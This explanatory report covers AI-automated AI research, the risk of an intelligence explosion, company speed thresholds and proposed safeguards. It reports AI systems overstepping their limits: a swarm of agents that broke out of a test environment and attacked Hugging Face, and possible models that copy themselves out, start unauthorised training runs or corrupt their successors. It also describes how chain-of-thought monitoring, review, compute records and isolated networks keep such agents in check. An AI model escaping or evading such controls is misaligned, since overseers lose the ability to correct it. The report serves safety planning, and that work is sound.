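# Preparing for an intelligence explosion: warning signs of accelerating AI progress and safeguards for automated AI research

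## How AI could speed up AI research

AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the AI research and development work that people did before. This work ranges from writing code and running experiments to deciding which questions to study. The leading AI companies already use their own models for much of their coding, and several aim to automate the whole process. Since this research produces better AI, and better AI can do more of the research, some researchers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI's improvements to AI keep speeding up progress until AI far exceeds human ability. Others doubt that progress will speed up much. A large speed-up could bring dangerous abilities before companies and governments have prepared for them.

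### Where AI progress comes from

An AI model learns by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The amount of calculation this takes is called training compute, and using more of it usually produces a better model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was essentially a larger version of GPT-2, but it could write working computer code and hold a conversation, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Companies get more compute by buying more chips, and chip designers help by making each chip faster or cheaper.

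The other source is software progress, meaning improvement in AI from better algorithms, data, training methods and tools with computing power held fixed. It includes changes to a model's internal design and to the programs around a finished model that let it browse the web or split a job among several copies of itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered estimates of the pace of software progress in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For language models, the research group Epoch AI had calculated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a model of given ability had fallen faster, halving in under four months. Eth and Davidson used a working estimate of six months, between these two figures.

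Effective compute combines the two sources into a single measure by multiplying training compute by the gain from better software. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has three times as many chips, so it can use 300 units. Its software doubles in efficiency every six months, so each unit now achieves four times as much. The new model's effective compute is 1,200 units, twelve times the original. If the company had bought no more chips, it would still have reached 400. The measure is rough. For example, OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model for conversation. This made the model far more useful, but nobody has a good way to express that gain as a multiple of compute.

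### The feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

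A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by software progress alone, without more or better chips. Sceptics often object that AI still needs hardware, and that nobody can build chip factories quickly. Eth and Davidson responded by asking what would happen with no new hardware at all.

The argument starts from a company whose AI can do everything a remote employee in AI research can. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model can afterwards run a great many copies. Forethought estimated the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. These copies work on improving AI software. If they find a way to run the same model on half the compute, the company can run twice as many copies, or a larger and more capable model,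 without buying more chips. This stronger workforce then looks for the next improvement.

Eth and Davidson guessed that the extra labour could cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two, but acknowledged how uncertain this is. The first AI able to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of computation to equal one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency improved. Progress would also keep accelerating only if each doubling of software efficiency took less than twice the research effort of the one before. They judged from past data that this condition probably holds, but acknowledged that months-long training runs and scarce compute for experiments would slow progress.

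### Why automation need not end in an explosion

AI companies usually speak of "recursive self-improvement", but they mean different things by it. According to the Associated Press' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some apply the term to any help AI gives in improving models, others only to AI that improves models entirely on its own. In the broader sense, it is not new, since people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun told the agency.

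The amount of automation is distinct from the speed of progress. Under partial automation, AI does some research tasks and people do the rest, which today usually means choosing problems and judging results. Under full automation, AI systems run the entire process. An intelligence explosion is the further claim that progress would then keep accelerating.

Partial automation can fall well short of that, because the tasks left to people limit the speedup. For example, a project might take 100 days, with 90 for coding and experiments and 10 for decisions that only people can make. Even if AI cut the 90 days to zero, the project would still take 10, so the speedup could not exceed tenfold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that once the company's model Claude was writing most of its code, human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

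By itself, a gain in one person's output is weak evidence of how fast the field is moving. The researcher speed-up is how many times more work a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The pace of progress is how fast the abilities of a company's best models improve, compared with a stated earlier period. The researcher speed-up is the larger of the two, since a researcher who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for chips to run the experiments. Even so, Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

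Fully automating AI research would remove the limit set by human labour, but other limits would remain. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a study for the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) noted that full automation might do no more than sustain the current trend if compute runs short and new ideas get harder to find. AI could also become much better at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, without improving as much at messier work. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. It thinks AI will more likely do most of the development while people still set the direction, and it considers AI that builds its own successors a further possibility. Even then, Anthropic observed, greater intelligence could not reveal in a week what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election.

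### Why a speed-up would be dangerous

Companies have reasons besides beating their rivals to want automated research. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher would also work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values, and on defences against hostile AI. The worry is that automated research could produce more capable AI before it produces these safeguards.

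A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the risk from AI doing AI research. Safeguards take time to develop and test, and laws take longer to pass. Anthropic's Claude Mythos sharply increased AI's ability to attack computer systems, and in the most worrying scenarios Fist and colleagues considered, jumps of that size would happen every week or even every day. In computer security, defenders with early access to a new model can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Defenders have much less opportunity to do this in biology. If AI made it easier to engineer a virus, nobody could fix people's vulnerability to it in advance, as they can with software, and faster progress would leave less time to prepare vaccines and other countermeasures.

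As AI does more of the research, people may also read and understand less of it. Today's models rarely misbehave, but Anthropic warned that such faults could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. One of the main checks on misbehavior is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that companies can rely on this check less and less (reported in Jeremy Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable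 swarm, just as badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe.

Automated AI research could also concentrate power. Companies use their own models internally, often before the public has them, a practice called internal deployment. If automated research moved fast, one company's internal models could pull far ahead of everything available outside and give it a great advantage in business, persuasion or cyber operations. Fist and colleagues called this speculative but pointed to what companies have done with such advantages before. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch East India Company secured a world monopoly on nutmeg by killing, enslaving or expelling most of the people of the Banda Islands. A government that controlled the leading systems could use them against its own citizens, for instance by keeping the whole population under surveillance.

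The prospect of such a lead makes the other dangers worse. Each company has reason to fear coming second, and therefore to shift staff and chips from monitoring to faster research. States face the same pressure. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone mostly changes who is in the lead.

Most of this is reasoning about a situation that has not yet occurred. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but it does not show how much a speed-up would worsen the problem. Fist and colleagues concluded that the risks are hard to assess on present evidence but serious enough to justify preparing now.

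### Why counting chips is not enough

Most proposals for governing AI start from hardware. A government can track who owns large numbers of advanced chips, or require safety tests for any model whose training compute exceeds a set amount. Software progress weakens these rules because it reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. If a law requires tests above 1,000 units of compute and software efficiency doubles every six months, a company can match a 1,000-unit model with 250 units after a year and avoid the tests. If automated research shortened the doubling time to one month, the company could do this after two months, and after ten months it would need less than one unit. Tracking chips would not reveal this progress, because it requires no new hardware.

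Forethought considered hardware rules a useful start, but said governments would also have to track research progress inside companies and test the strongest models deployed internally. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing figures on roughly these matters: how much of a company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

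### What the companies aim for

OpenAI has set the most definite goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn described this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI did not commit to pursuing full self-improvement. It wrote that it does not yet know how to reach it safely, and that a rapid version is not necessarily something to pursue.

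Anthropic's leaders have made forecasts, while OpenAI has set a target, and their tone has changed during 2026. In January, Amodei predicted that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. By September, he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still rejects a pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. On December 4, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

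In March 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its Grok models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. In May, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described all the leading labs as "quite focused" on self-improving AI. Microsoft has a different aim. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wants advanced systems that work within limits and without a high degree of autonomy.

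### Five views on how to prepare

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast automated AI research advances, without necessarily stopping it. A pacing plan needs a threshold, which is a level of ability or speed at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop. It also needs warning signs, which are measurements chosen in advance to show that a dangerous threshold is near.

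People disagree about whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion, and about how to respond to the risk. One proposal is for companies to set a maximum speed of progress in advance and stop if they reach it. Another would let the research continue if companies have strong safeguards working before AI takes it over. Advocates of transparency want companies to open the work to outside scrutiny now, so that governments can learn to recognise a speed-up and respond to it. Others would slow automated AI research by agreement or ban it by law, because they do not trust companies to control what it produces. Sceptics expect limits on compute, data and good ideas to prevent an explosion, however much of the research AI does.

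## Stopping at a set speed of progress

A company can prepare for a speed-up by measuring how fast its software improves, naming a speed it considers dangerous, and promising to halt development as it approaches that speed unless it has strong safeguards. Davidson, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed this to Anthropic's staff in a September 2023 talk. That same month, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

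### The case for deciding early

Davidson thought it possible, though far from certain, that AI able to do all of a company's research would make software progress ten times as fast. Epoch AI's figures at the time implied that training algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so ten years of gains in a single year would multiply efficiency by about 10,000. That is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to nearly GPT-4, but it would start from a system that already matched the company's best researchers. Extremely dangerous abilities might appear during that year, and methods that had kept weaker models under control might stop working, so this is when a company would have most reason to slow down.

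By then, competition would make it hard for companies to choose caution. Companies can estimate how many chips their rivals have, and so roughly how quickly their rivals' models will improve, but they cannot see their rivals' software progress. A company that suspects a rival is about to surge ahead has a reason to hurry, even if the suspicion is wrong. Davidson argued that companies would have less to fear from one another if a trusted outside body had to approve each company's largest decisions.

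A company that expects no speed-up also gives up almost nothing by promising early to stop if one happens, so people who disagree about an intelligence explosion can still agree on the commitment. The danger doesn't depend on an explosion either, since Davidson thought a tenfold burst would be frightening even if diminishing returns soon ended it. However, a company has to start measuring its pace of progress before the speed-up begins, because it cannot tell that the pace has doubled without a record of what it was before.

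### Why danger is set at three and the warning at two

Davidson made the proposal more precise in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he presented as a rough research note. He set the danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 12 months in those years. At three times the speed, it would halve every 4 months, so after a year the company would need an eighth of the compute for the same result, rather than half.

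A speed-up multiplies the number of halvings in a year, so the yearly gain grows much faster than the speed. The gain also depends heavily on the starting pace. The last two columns below start from a six-month doubling time, Eth and Davidson's working estimate.

| Speed of software progress | Halving time, starting from 12 months | Gain in a year | Halving time, starting from 6 months | Gain in a year |
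|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 2× | 6 months | 4× |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4× | 3 months | 16× |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 8× | 2 months | 64× |
| Five times as fast | 2.4 months | 32× | 1.2 months | 1,024× |

Davidson chose a threefold speed-up partly because it would probably require AI that could automate more than three-quarters of the tasks in AI research. An eightfold gain in a year is also like going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no additional training compute, except that the company would start from a model that might already be close to posing extreme risks. Prompting, fine-tuning and the tools around models would also improve three times as fast. Progress might be considerably faster soon after a company observed the threefold speed-up.

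The warning comes at a twofold speed-up so that a company has time to stop and either install safeguards or establish that the alarm was false. If it waited until it measured a threefold speed-up, the dangerous kind of AI would already be developing its own successors. Both numbers are judgements, and nobody has evidence that the risk rises sharply between them.

### The two warning signs

A company reaches the first warning sign when it has already made three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the 12-month example, this means cutting training requirements eightfold in 18 months, when the old pace would have cut them a little under threefold. Davidson wanted companies to measure progress every two months and to count gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. The 18-month period is long because a short run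 of lucky discoveries could otherwise trigger the warning. If the company has strong evidence that AI is responsible, luck is a less likely explanation, so one year's progress in six months is enough.

A company cannot rely on its record of past progress to foresee a sudden jump, in which one new model takes it from almost no speed-up to a dangerous one. Davidson therefore added a test of whether each new model can do many AI research tasks alone. In his example there are ten tasks, and the company argues that a model unable to complete five of them will not speed up progress greatly, though it might speed it up by 50 per cent. It only has to be very implausible that a model could fail the test and still triple the pace of progress; the test need not predict the size of the speed-up. The company gives each model the best available tools to avoid underestimating it, and writes harder tests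 as models come close to passing.

A company that reaches either sign pauses unless it already has the safeguards, mainly security against theft by a state, protection against AI that corrupts the training of its successors, and outside approval of major decisions. Davidson also wanted companies to write speed limits into their policies. A company would work out and publish how fast it could safely advance with its existing procedures, and promise not to go faster. Faster progress leaves less time to repeat tests, consult outside overseers and find out what a new model can do, and less time for a whistleblower to come forward. In 2023 Davidson offered no figure for the limit, but thought no company was ready for tenfold progress. The limit could rise as a company's procedures improved.

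Two days after the note came out, Eth and Davidson offered a looser version in their longer Forethought study. They suggested that companies avoid building systems that would speed up software progress beyond some threshold, for example five times the recent pace, without specific precautions. They did not argue for five over three. To stop in time, a company would leave a buffer below the threshold. It would track its software progress, test each system on research tasks, and extrapolate from how much AI already raised its employees' productivity. Eth and Davidson also wanted companies to disclose these measurements to trusted third parties, and to assess a model's ability to automate research before training it and again before releasing it. They thought such measures might reinforce one another, since companies would find it easier to reach further agreements if they could verify that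 no rival was racing ahead.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic adopted a speed threshold only after several revisions to its policy, which are listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The 2023 policy had a threshold for AI that could replicate and adapt by itself, but none specifically for AI research. In October 2024 the company added one for AI that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into a lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and a higher one, the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling".

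Under version 3.0, from February 2026, AI would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This doubling could mean either twice the progress in AI's abilities or twice the output of each researcher. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in abilities.

The current wording dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. A company model can cross the threshold in two ways. One is that it could "fully substitute for" all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

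- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- The pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has sustained without them, over at least three model generations.
- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
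- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's doubling is a larger change than Davidson's. Davidson counted only software progress, while Anthropic counts everything that makes models better, including compute. In Anthropic's worked example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew only threefold, software would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of software progress in one. With these numbers, Anthropic's threshold is at the level Davidson considered dangerous, well past the level he proposed as a warning. The match is approximate because the two baselines differ.

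Such a change requires an even larger speed-up in researchers' work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organisation METR argues that for software alone to double overall progress, software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding new software ideas takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so doubling the pace takes four times the work and tripling it takes nine. Cotra used a range of four to nine to allow for uncertainty, then raised her estimate to about ten because the remaining ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. By the time a company meets Anthropic's threshold, its researchers may be doing ten days' work every day.

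The April clarification makes a large difference in the same model. If AI doubled researchers' output, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. Since software accounts for half of normal progress in Anthropic's example, the overall pace would rise by only about 20 per cent. A threshold based on researchers' output would therefore have been reached much earlier.

### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

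OpenAI set a higher speed in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The framework defines its "Critical" level for self-improvement as either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold speed-up in progress sustained for several months. At that speed, a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, would take a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. If compute grew no faster than before and had supplied half of past progress, software would have to improve about nine times as fast for overall progress to be five times as fast.

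The framework also has a lower level, "High". A model reaches it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with the researchers' position in 2024. OpenAI committed to stronger security at High, and to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. The commitment to halt is closer to Davidson's proposal than anything Anthropic now promises, although the speed of progress that triggers it is much higher. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, OpenAI treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called model autonomy.

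Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets an acceleration threshold at the point where using AI in development has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. It does not specify how much faster or which years to compare against. A separate automation threshold covers AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Crossing either threshold calls for tighter security and a reasoned case for safety before large-scale deployment, including deployment inside the company. In the first version, from May 2024, the lower threshold was a model that could significantly accelerate research at a leading company if widely deployed. The later wording requires the acceleration to have already happened, so it gives less warning.

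### Would the alarm come in time?

Davidson's 18-month measure could trigger too late even if progress speeds up smoothly. Suppose a company's pace climbs steadily from the 2020–23 level to three times that level over 18 months. Its average pace over the period is twice the 2020–23 level, so it completes three years' worth of progress only on the day it reaches the danger threshold. The six-month measure would trigger after a year, at a pace of about 2.3 times the 2020–23 level, leaving six months to spare. But a company can rely on that measure only when it is already highly confident that AI is causing the speed-up.

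Much therefore depends on the test of research tasks, which is hard to design because models have become so capable. OpenAI's automated research intern already handles some tasks that would take a skilled researcher days. A company that had built a test from the shorter tasks common in 2025, and had promised to stop when a model passed it, would probably have stopped by now. Davidson allowed for harder tests later, but each replacement gives a company that wants to continue a chance to raise the threshold. Tests that models still fail are also hard to find. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its own research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like.

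Anthropic's policy partly addresses this, because the company may act on a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Forecasts can reveal an acceleration earlier than measurements do, but they rely more on the forecasters' judgement. This is one reason Davidson wanted a responsible third party to approve any decision to advance quickly.

### Choosing a baseline and a cause

A company that compares its pace of progress only with the previous year's can miss a large change. If its pace rose by half each year, no annual comparison would show a doubling, but after two years the company would be progressing 2.25 times as fast. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Davidson's baseline ends in 2023, when AI contributed little to research.

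Anthropic's July baseline also excludes periods when AI did a significant share of the work, because early help from AI would otherwise raise the baseline and hide part of the speed-up. But the company has to decide when AI's contribution became significant, and using the fastest earlier period as the standard makes the threshold harder to reach. Version 3.0 named the years in its baseline, so outsiders at least knew which period the company was using, though they could not check its internal progress from the years alone.

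Measuring the speed of progress correctly does not show what caused it. Davidson expected the cause to be fairly obvious to people inside the company, and proposed staff surveys and randomised trials for doubtful cases. The company might randomly assign some work to be done with AI and some without, then compare the results. This would also let outsiders see some of the basis for the company's judgement. However, a trial on individual tasks measures only the researcher speed-up, so it would not settle whether AI caused the faster overall progress. Both Davidson and Anthropic require only that AI be a plausible cause, so a company cannot avoid the threshold just by pointing out that the evidence is incomplete.

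In July, Anthropic addressed a harder case, in which ideas become so much harder to find that progress would halve without AI, but AI makes up the whole difference. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, but it would look normal. Anthropic decided that this does not meet its threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, because the normal trend might continue. That is reasonable if the only worry is speed. But a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, and it could accelerate quickly if some other obstacle eased, such as a shortage of chips. People might also understand less of the research AI was doing, whatever its speed. Davidson's 18-month measure would not detect this case either, though the test of research tasks might.

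### The cost of a false alarm

In the 2023 talk, Davidson described an extreme version of an argument he had often heard from economists, that scarce inputs other than labour would limit the speed-up to two or three times, however many AI researchers a company had. If so, a company might double its pace and stop as promised when it was nowhere near a runaway process. Any warning sign that appears early enough to be useful will sometimes be a false alarm like this.

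Davidson's rules reduce this drawback in several ways. The long measuring period filters out brief runs of luck. If three years' worth of progress happens in 18 months, the company pauses, at least temporarily, while it works out whether AI is responsible and whether the pace will last. If a model passes the test but the company doubts that it would speed up research much, a small group of employees can try it while the pause continues. If the company then decides to proceed, it reviews the decision every month for six months and sets a new test that would trigger another pause.

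A company that already has the safeguards in place does not have to pause, so the harm from a false alarm is mostly the time other companies lose finishing safeguards they should have been building anyway. If those safeguards take years, however, the harm could be very great, and a company might look for reasons to disbelieve the measurement.

### Falling behind a less careful rival

A company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Davidson allowed for this by letting a company exceed its speed limit if keeping to it would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". He made no such exception for the pause at the warning signs.

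Two companies in a close race could each regard the other as the careless one, and then the limit would restrain neither. The word "demonstrably" helps because it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to go faster. An outside body could judge the evidence, which the company would otherwise judge for itself.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to stop. Under the earlier policy, it would have stopped training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones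 would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The change divided people who follow Anthropic. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, says the company had always been able to revise the policy and had expressly warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique, asks how far Anthropic had broken promises and benefited from the way people responded to them. If the defence is right, the old commitment was weaker than many outsiders believed, because Anthropic could withdraw it just when competition made it hard to keep.

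If Anthropic crosses the research threshold, it must now get an outside review of its risk report when the public version omits information essential to judging the risk. It must delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it must delay until it has made a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor that has, or will soon have, a comparable model can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches their safeguards.

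The commitment does not cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to. These terms almost completely answer the objection about rivals, but they remove the obligation when pressure to hurry would be greatest. A joint agreement or a law could restore the obligation by binding rivals as well.

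Anthropic has since accepted one small limit regardless of what others do. In November 2026 it announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström found the offer hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed, as an optimistic case, that a runaway process would take six more generations of models, in which case the waits would add 84 days in total.

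Unlike Davidson's limit, the waiting period does not depend on measuring progress, so it avoids disputes over baselines and causes. Its effect would grow if research sped up. A two-week wait adds about 12 per cent to the time between generations when each takes four months, but could double it if each took only two weeks. However, the wait applies only to the newest model, and older ones can continue the research in the meantime.

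## Safeguards before AI takes over the research

A speed limit gives a company time, but someone still has to build the safeguards that would make it safe to go on. Some researchers want a company to have certain safeguards working before AI does most of its research, whether or not progress has sped up by then, mainly because some safeguards take so long to build. A company can adopt a new rule in a week, but a secure data centre takes years to plan and build. Forethought warned in its study of a software intelligence explosion that companies that wait until they notice an acceleration may start too late.

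The danger can also grow while progress seems to continue at its normal pace, if AI's contribution to research only makes up for new ideas getting harder to find. Someone could still steal the model doing the research, and the model could still pass its faults to its successor. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, the writer Benjamin Todd called losing control of powerful AI "a mistake that can only be made once" and wanted work on alignment and control to advance before AI progress accelerates.

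In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed a version of this idea in which companies would adopt common limits on their models' abilities. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its capacity to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the proposal but had reservations about Pachocki's chosen measure of ability.

### The bare minimum proposal

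In 2024 an international group of scientists, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned about AI that carries out AI research by itself. They wanted no AI system to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and help. They did not specify what counts as approval, which means little if the person giving it does not understand the change. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to make the demand more specific in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They came from Chinese and Western institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the American non-profit Redwood Research, so their list of safeguards at least suggests what researchers in rival countries could agree on.

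They tied four recommendations to two thresholds. A company reaches the first when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate its AI development. The company reaches the second when AI could rapidly improve itself, without human involvement, until it was capable of causing a catastrophe.

| Recommendation | Applies from | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how each system is trained, tested and judged safe | Significant automation or acceleration | AI changes the process in a harmful way and nobody notices |
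| Tools detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power | Significant automation or acceleration | Agents start unauthorised training runs or do research on weapons of mass destruction |
| The company promptly tells its home government about potentially catastrophic risks | Significant automation or acceleration | Dangerous abilities appear inside a company before the state can respond |
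| Security stops both people and AI systems from stealing critical AI software | Possible rapid self-improvement | A thief, or an escaped AI, continues the development without safeguards |

A company can look for signs of the first threshold in its daily work, such as agents writing most of the code and running experiments from start to finish, or staff completing projects in a fraction of the time they used to take. The second threshold is harder to recognise because it concerns what could happen next. Warning signs would include agents that complete whole research projects unaided and new models that improve quickly with little human work. The company has to act on a forecast, because proof would come only after the improvement had happened.

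The leading companies have probably passed the first threshold, judging by OpenAI's research intern and the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace. If so, they should already have the first three safeguards working. The fourth applies later, but companies have to start on it early because the strongest kinds of security take years to build.

The list is deliberately short. In the Forethought note that set out his speed thresholds, Davidson asked for more safeguards, including outside approval of major decisions and a share of computing power reserved for alignment.

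### Security against theft

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, and can remove the model's restrictions. If the model can do AI research, the thief can also use copies of it to build the next one. Davidson considered a situation in which the world might need to pause AI development, for instance because nobody could find an alignment method that kept working as models improved. A careless state with a stolen model could make such a pause extremely hard to arrange.

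The model might also copy itself to systems outside the company's control. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already covers this possibility, but it lets companies set their own security goals based on the threats they can foresee.

The most detailed plan for stronger protection is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). SL5 is short for Security Level 5, a term from the American think tank RAND for security that could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states. The standard's primary intended users include companies approaching fully automated AI research. It is designed for an attack comparable to 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

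The design puts all model development on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, sealed areas hold the model weights and run only code that the company has tested and signed. AI models carry out their experiments in confined environments outside the sealed areas. A physical limit on the speed of each area's outgoing link protects the weights even if the other defences fail. At ten kilobytes a second, for example, a one-terabyte model file would take more than three years to leak out. The company would also vet staff according to how much access they have, and require two people to authorise critical operations.

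Much of this can't be added quickly. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, and companies can influence a chip's design only while the maker is still working on it. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher by March 2028, which could be before the protection is ready.

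Finished models are easier to guard than training runs or research ideas. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities for running them that companies can build today with proven technology. Training is harder to isolate because companies may want to spread it over several sites, which limits on outgoing data might make infeasible. Research ideas are the hardest to protect. RAND found that the most valuable ones are often compact and easy to transfer, so they can leak through many channels, including employees who remember them.

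The SL5 draft also does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models. It treats such a model as a kind of insider threat, and many of the defences against spies would work against one. But the gap matters a great deal for automated research, because the agents doing a company's research would have more opportunity than any other insider. Davidson wanted security that holds against the company's own best AI, even after it becomes better than any person at breaking into computers.

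### People who understand the new model

For each new model, some people at the company must be able to explain what went into its training, what the tests measured and why the results are evidence that it is safe. They need to know enough to notice when an agent has changed something important, though they do not have to read every line of code.

More research requires more checking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single national effort to build human-level AI, gives the example that a thirtyfold speed-up could require thirty times as many hours of human review, or more. A company with 20 full-time reviewers would then need 600, all expert enough to follow work at the frontier. The plan therefore recommends a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up development. Unlike the thresholds in company policies, this limit depends on how fast people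 can follow the work.

AI will probably do some of the reviewing. But an AI reviewer trained on the same data as the AI that wrote a change may have the same blind spots, so somebody has to check its reviews.

European rules give companies one reason to keep this knowledge. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's code of practice asks signatories to describe how each model has helped to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how they plan to develop it further over the next six months. An AI system could write that description too, so an inspector would learn more by questioning the staff in person.

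### A record of computing power

An AI agent cannot train a model or run large experiments without chips, so a complete record of chip use makes unauthorised work hard to hide. Dean and Larsen (2026) designed such a record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, mainly so that outsiders could check whether companies had slowed down, but it would also help staff detect unauthorised work. Each research job would have an entry listing its owner, the chips and hours it used, its code and data, the agent that started it, and any further jobs or agents it started. Staff could then trace a chain of automated work back to the person who started it.

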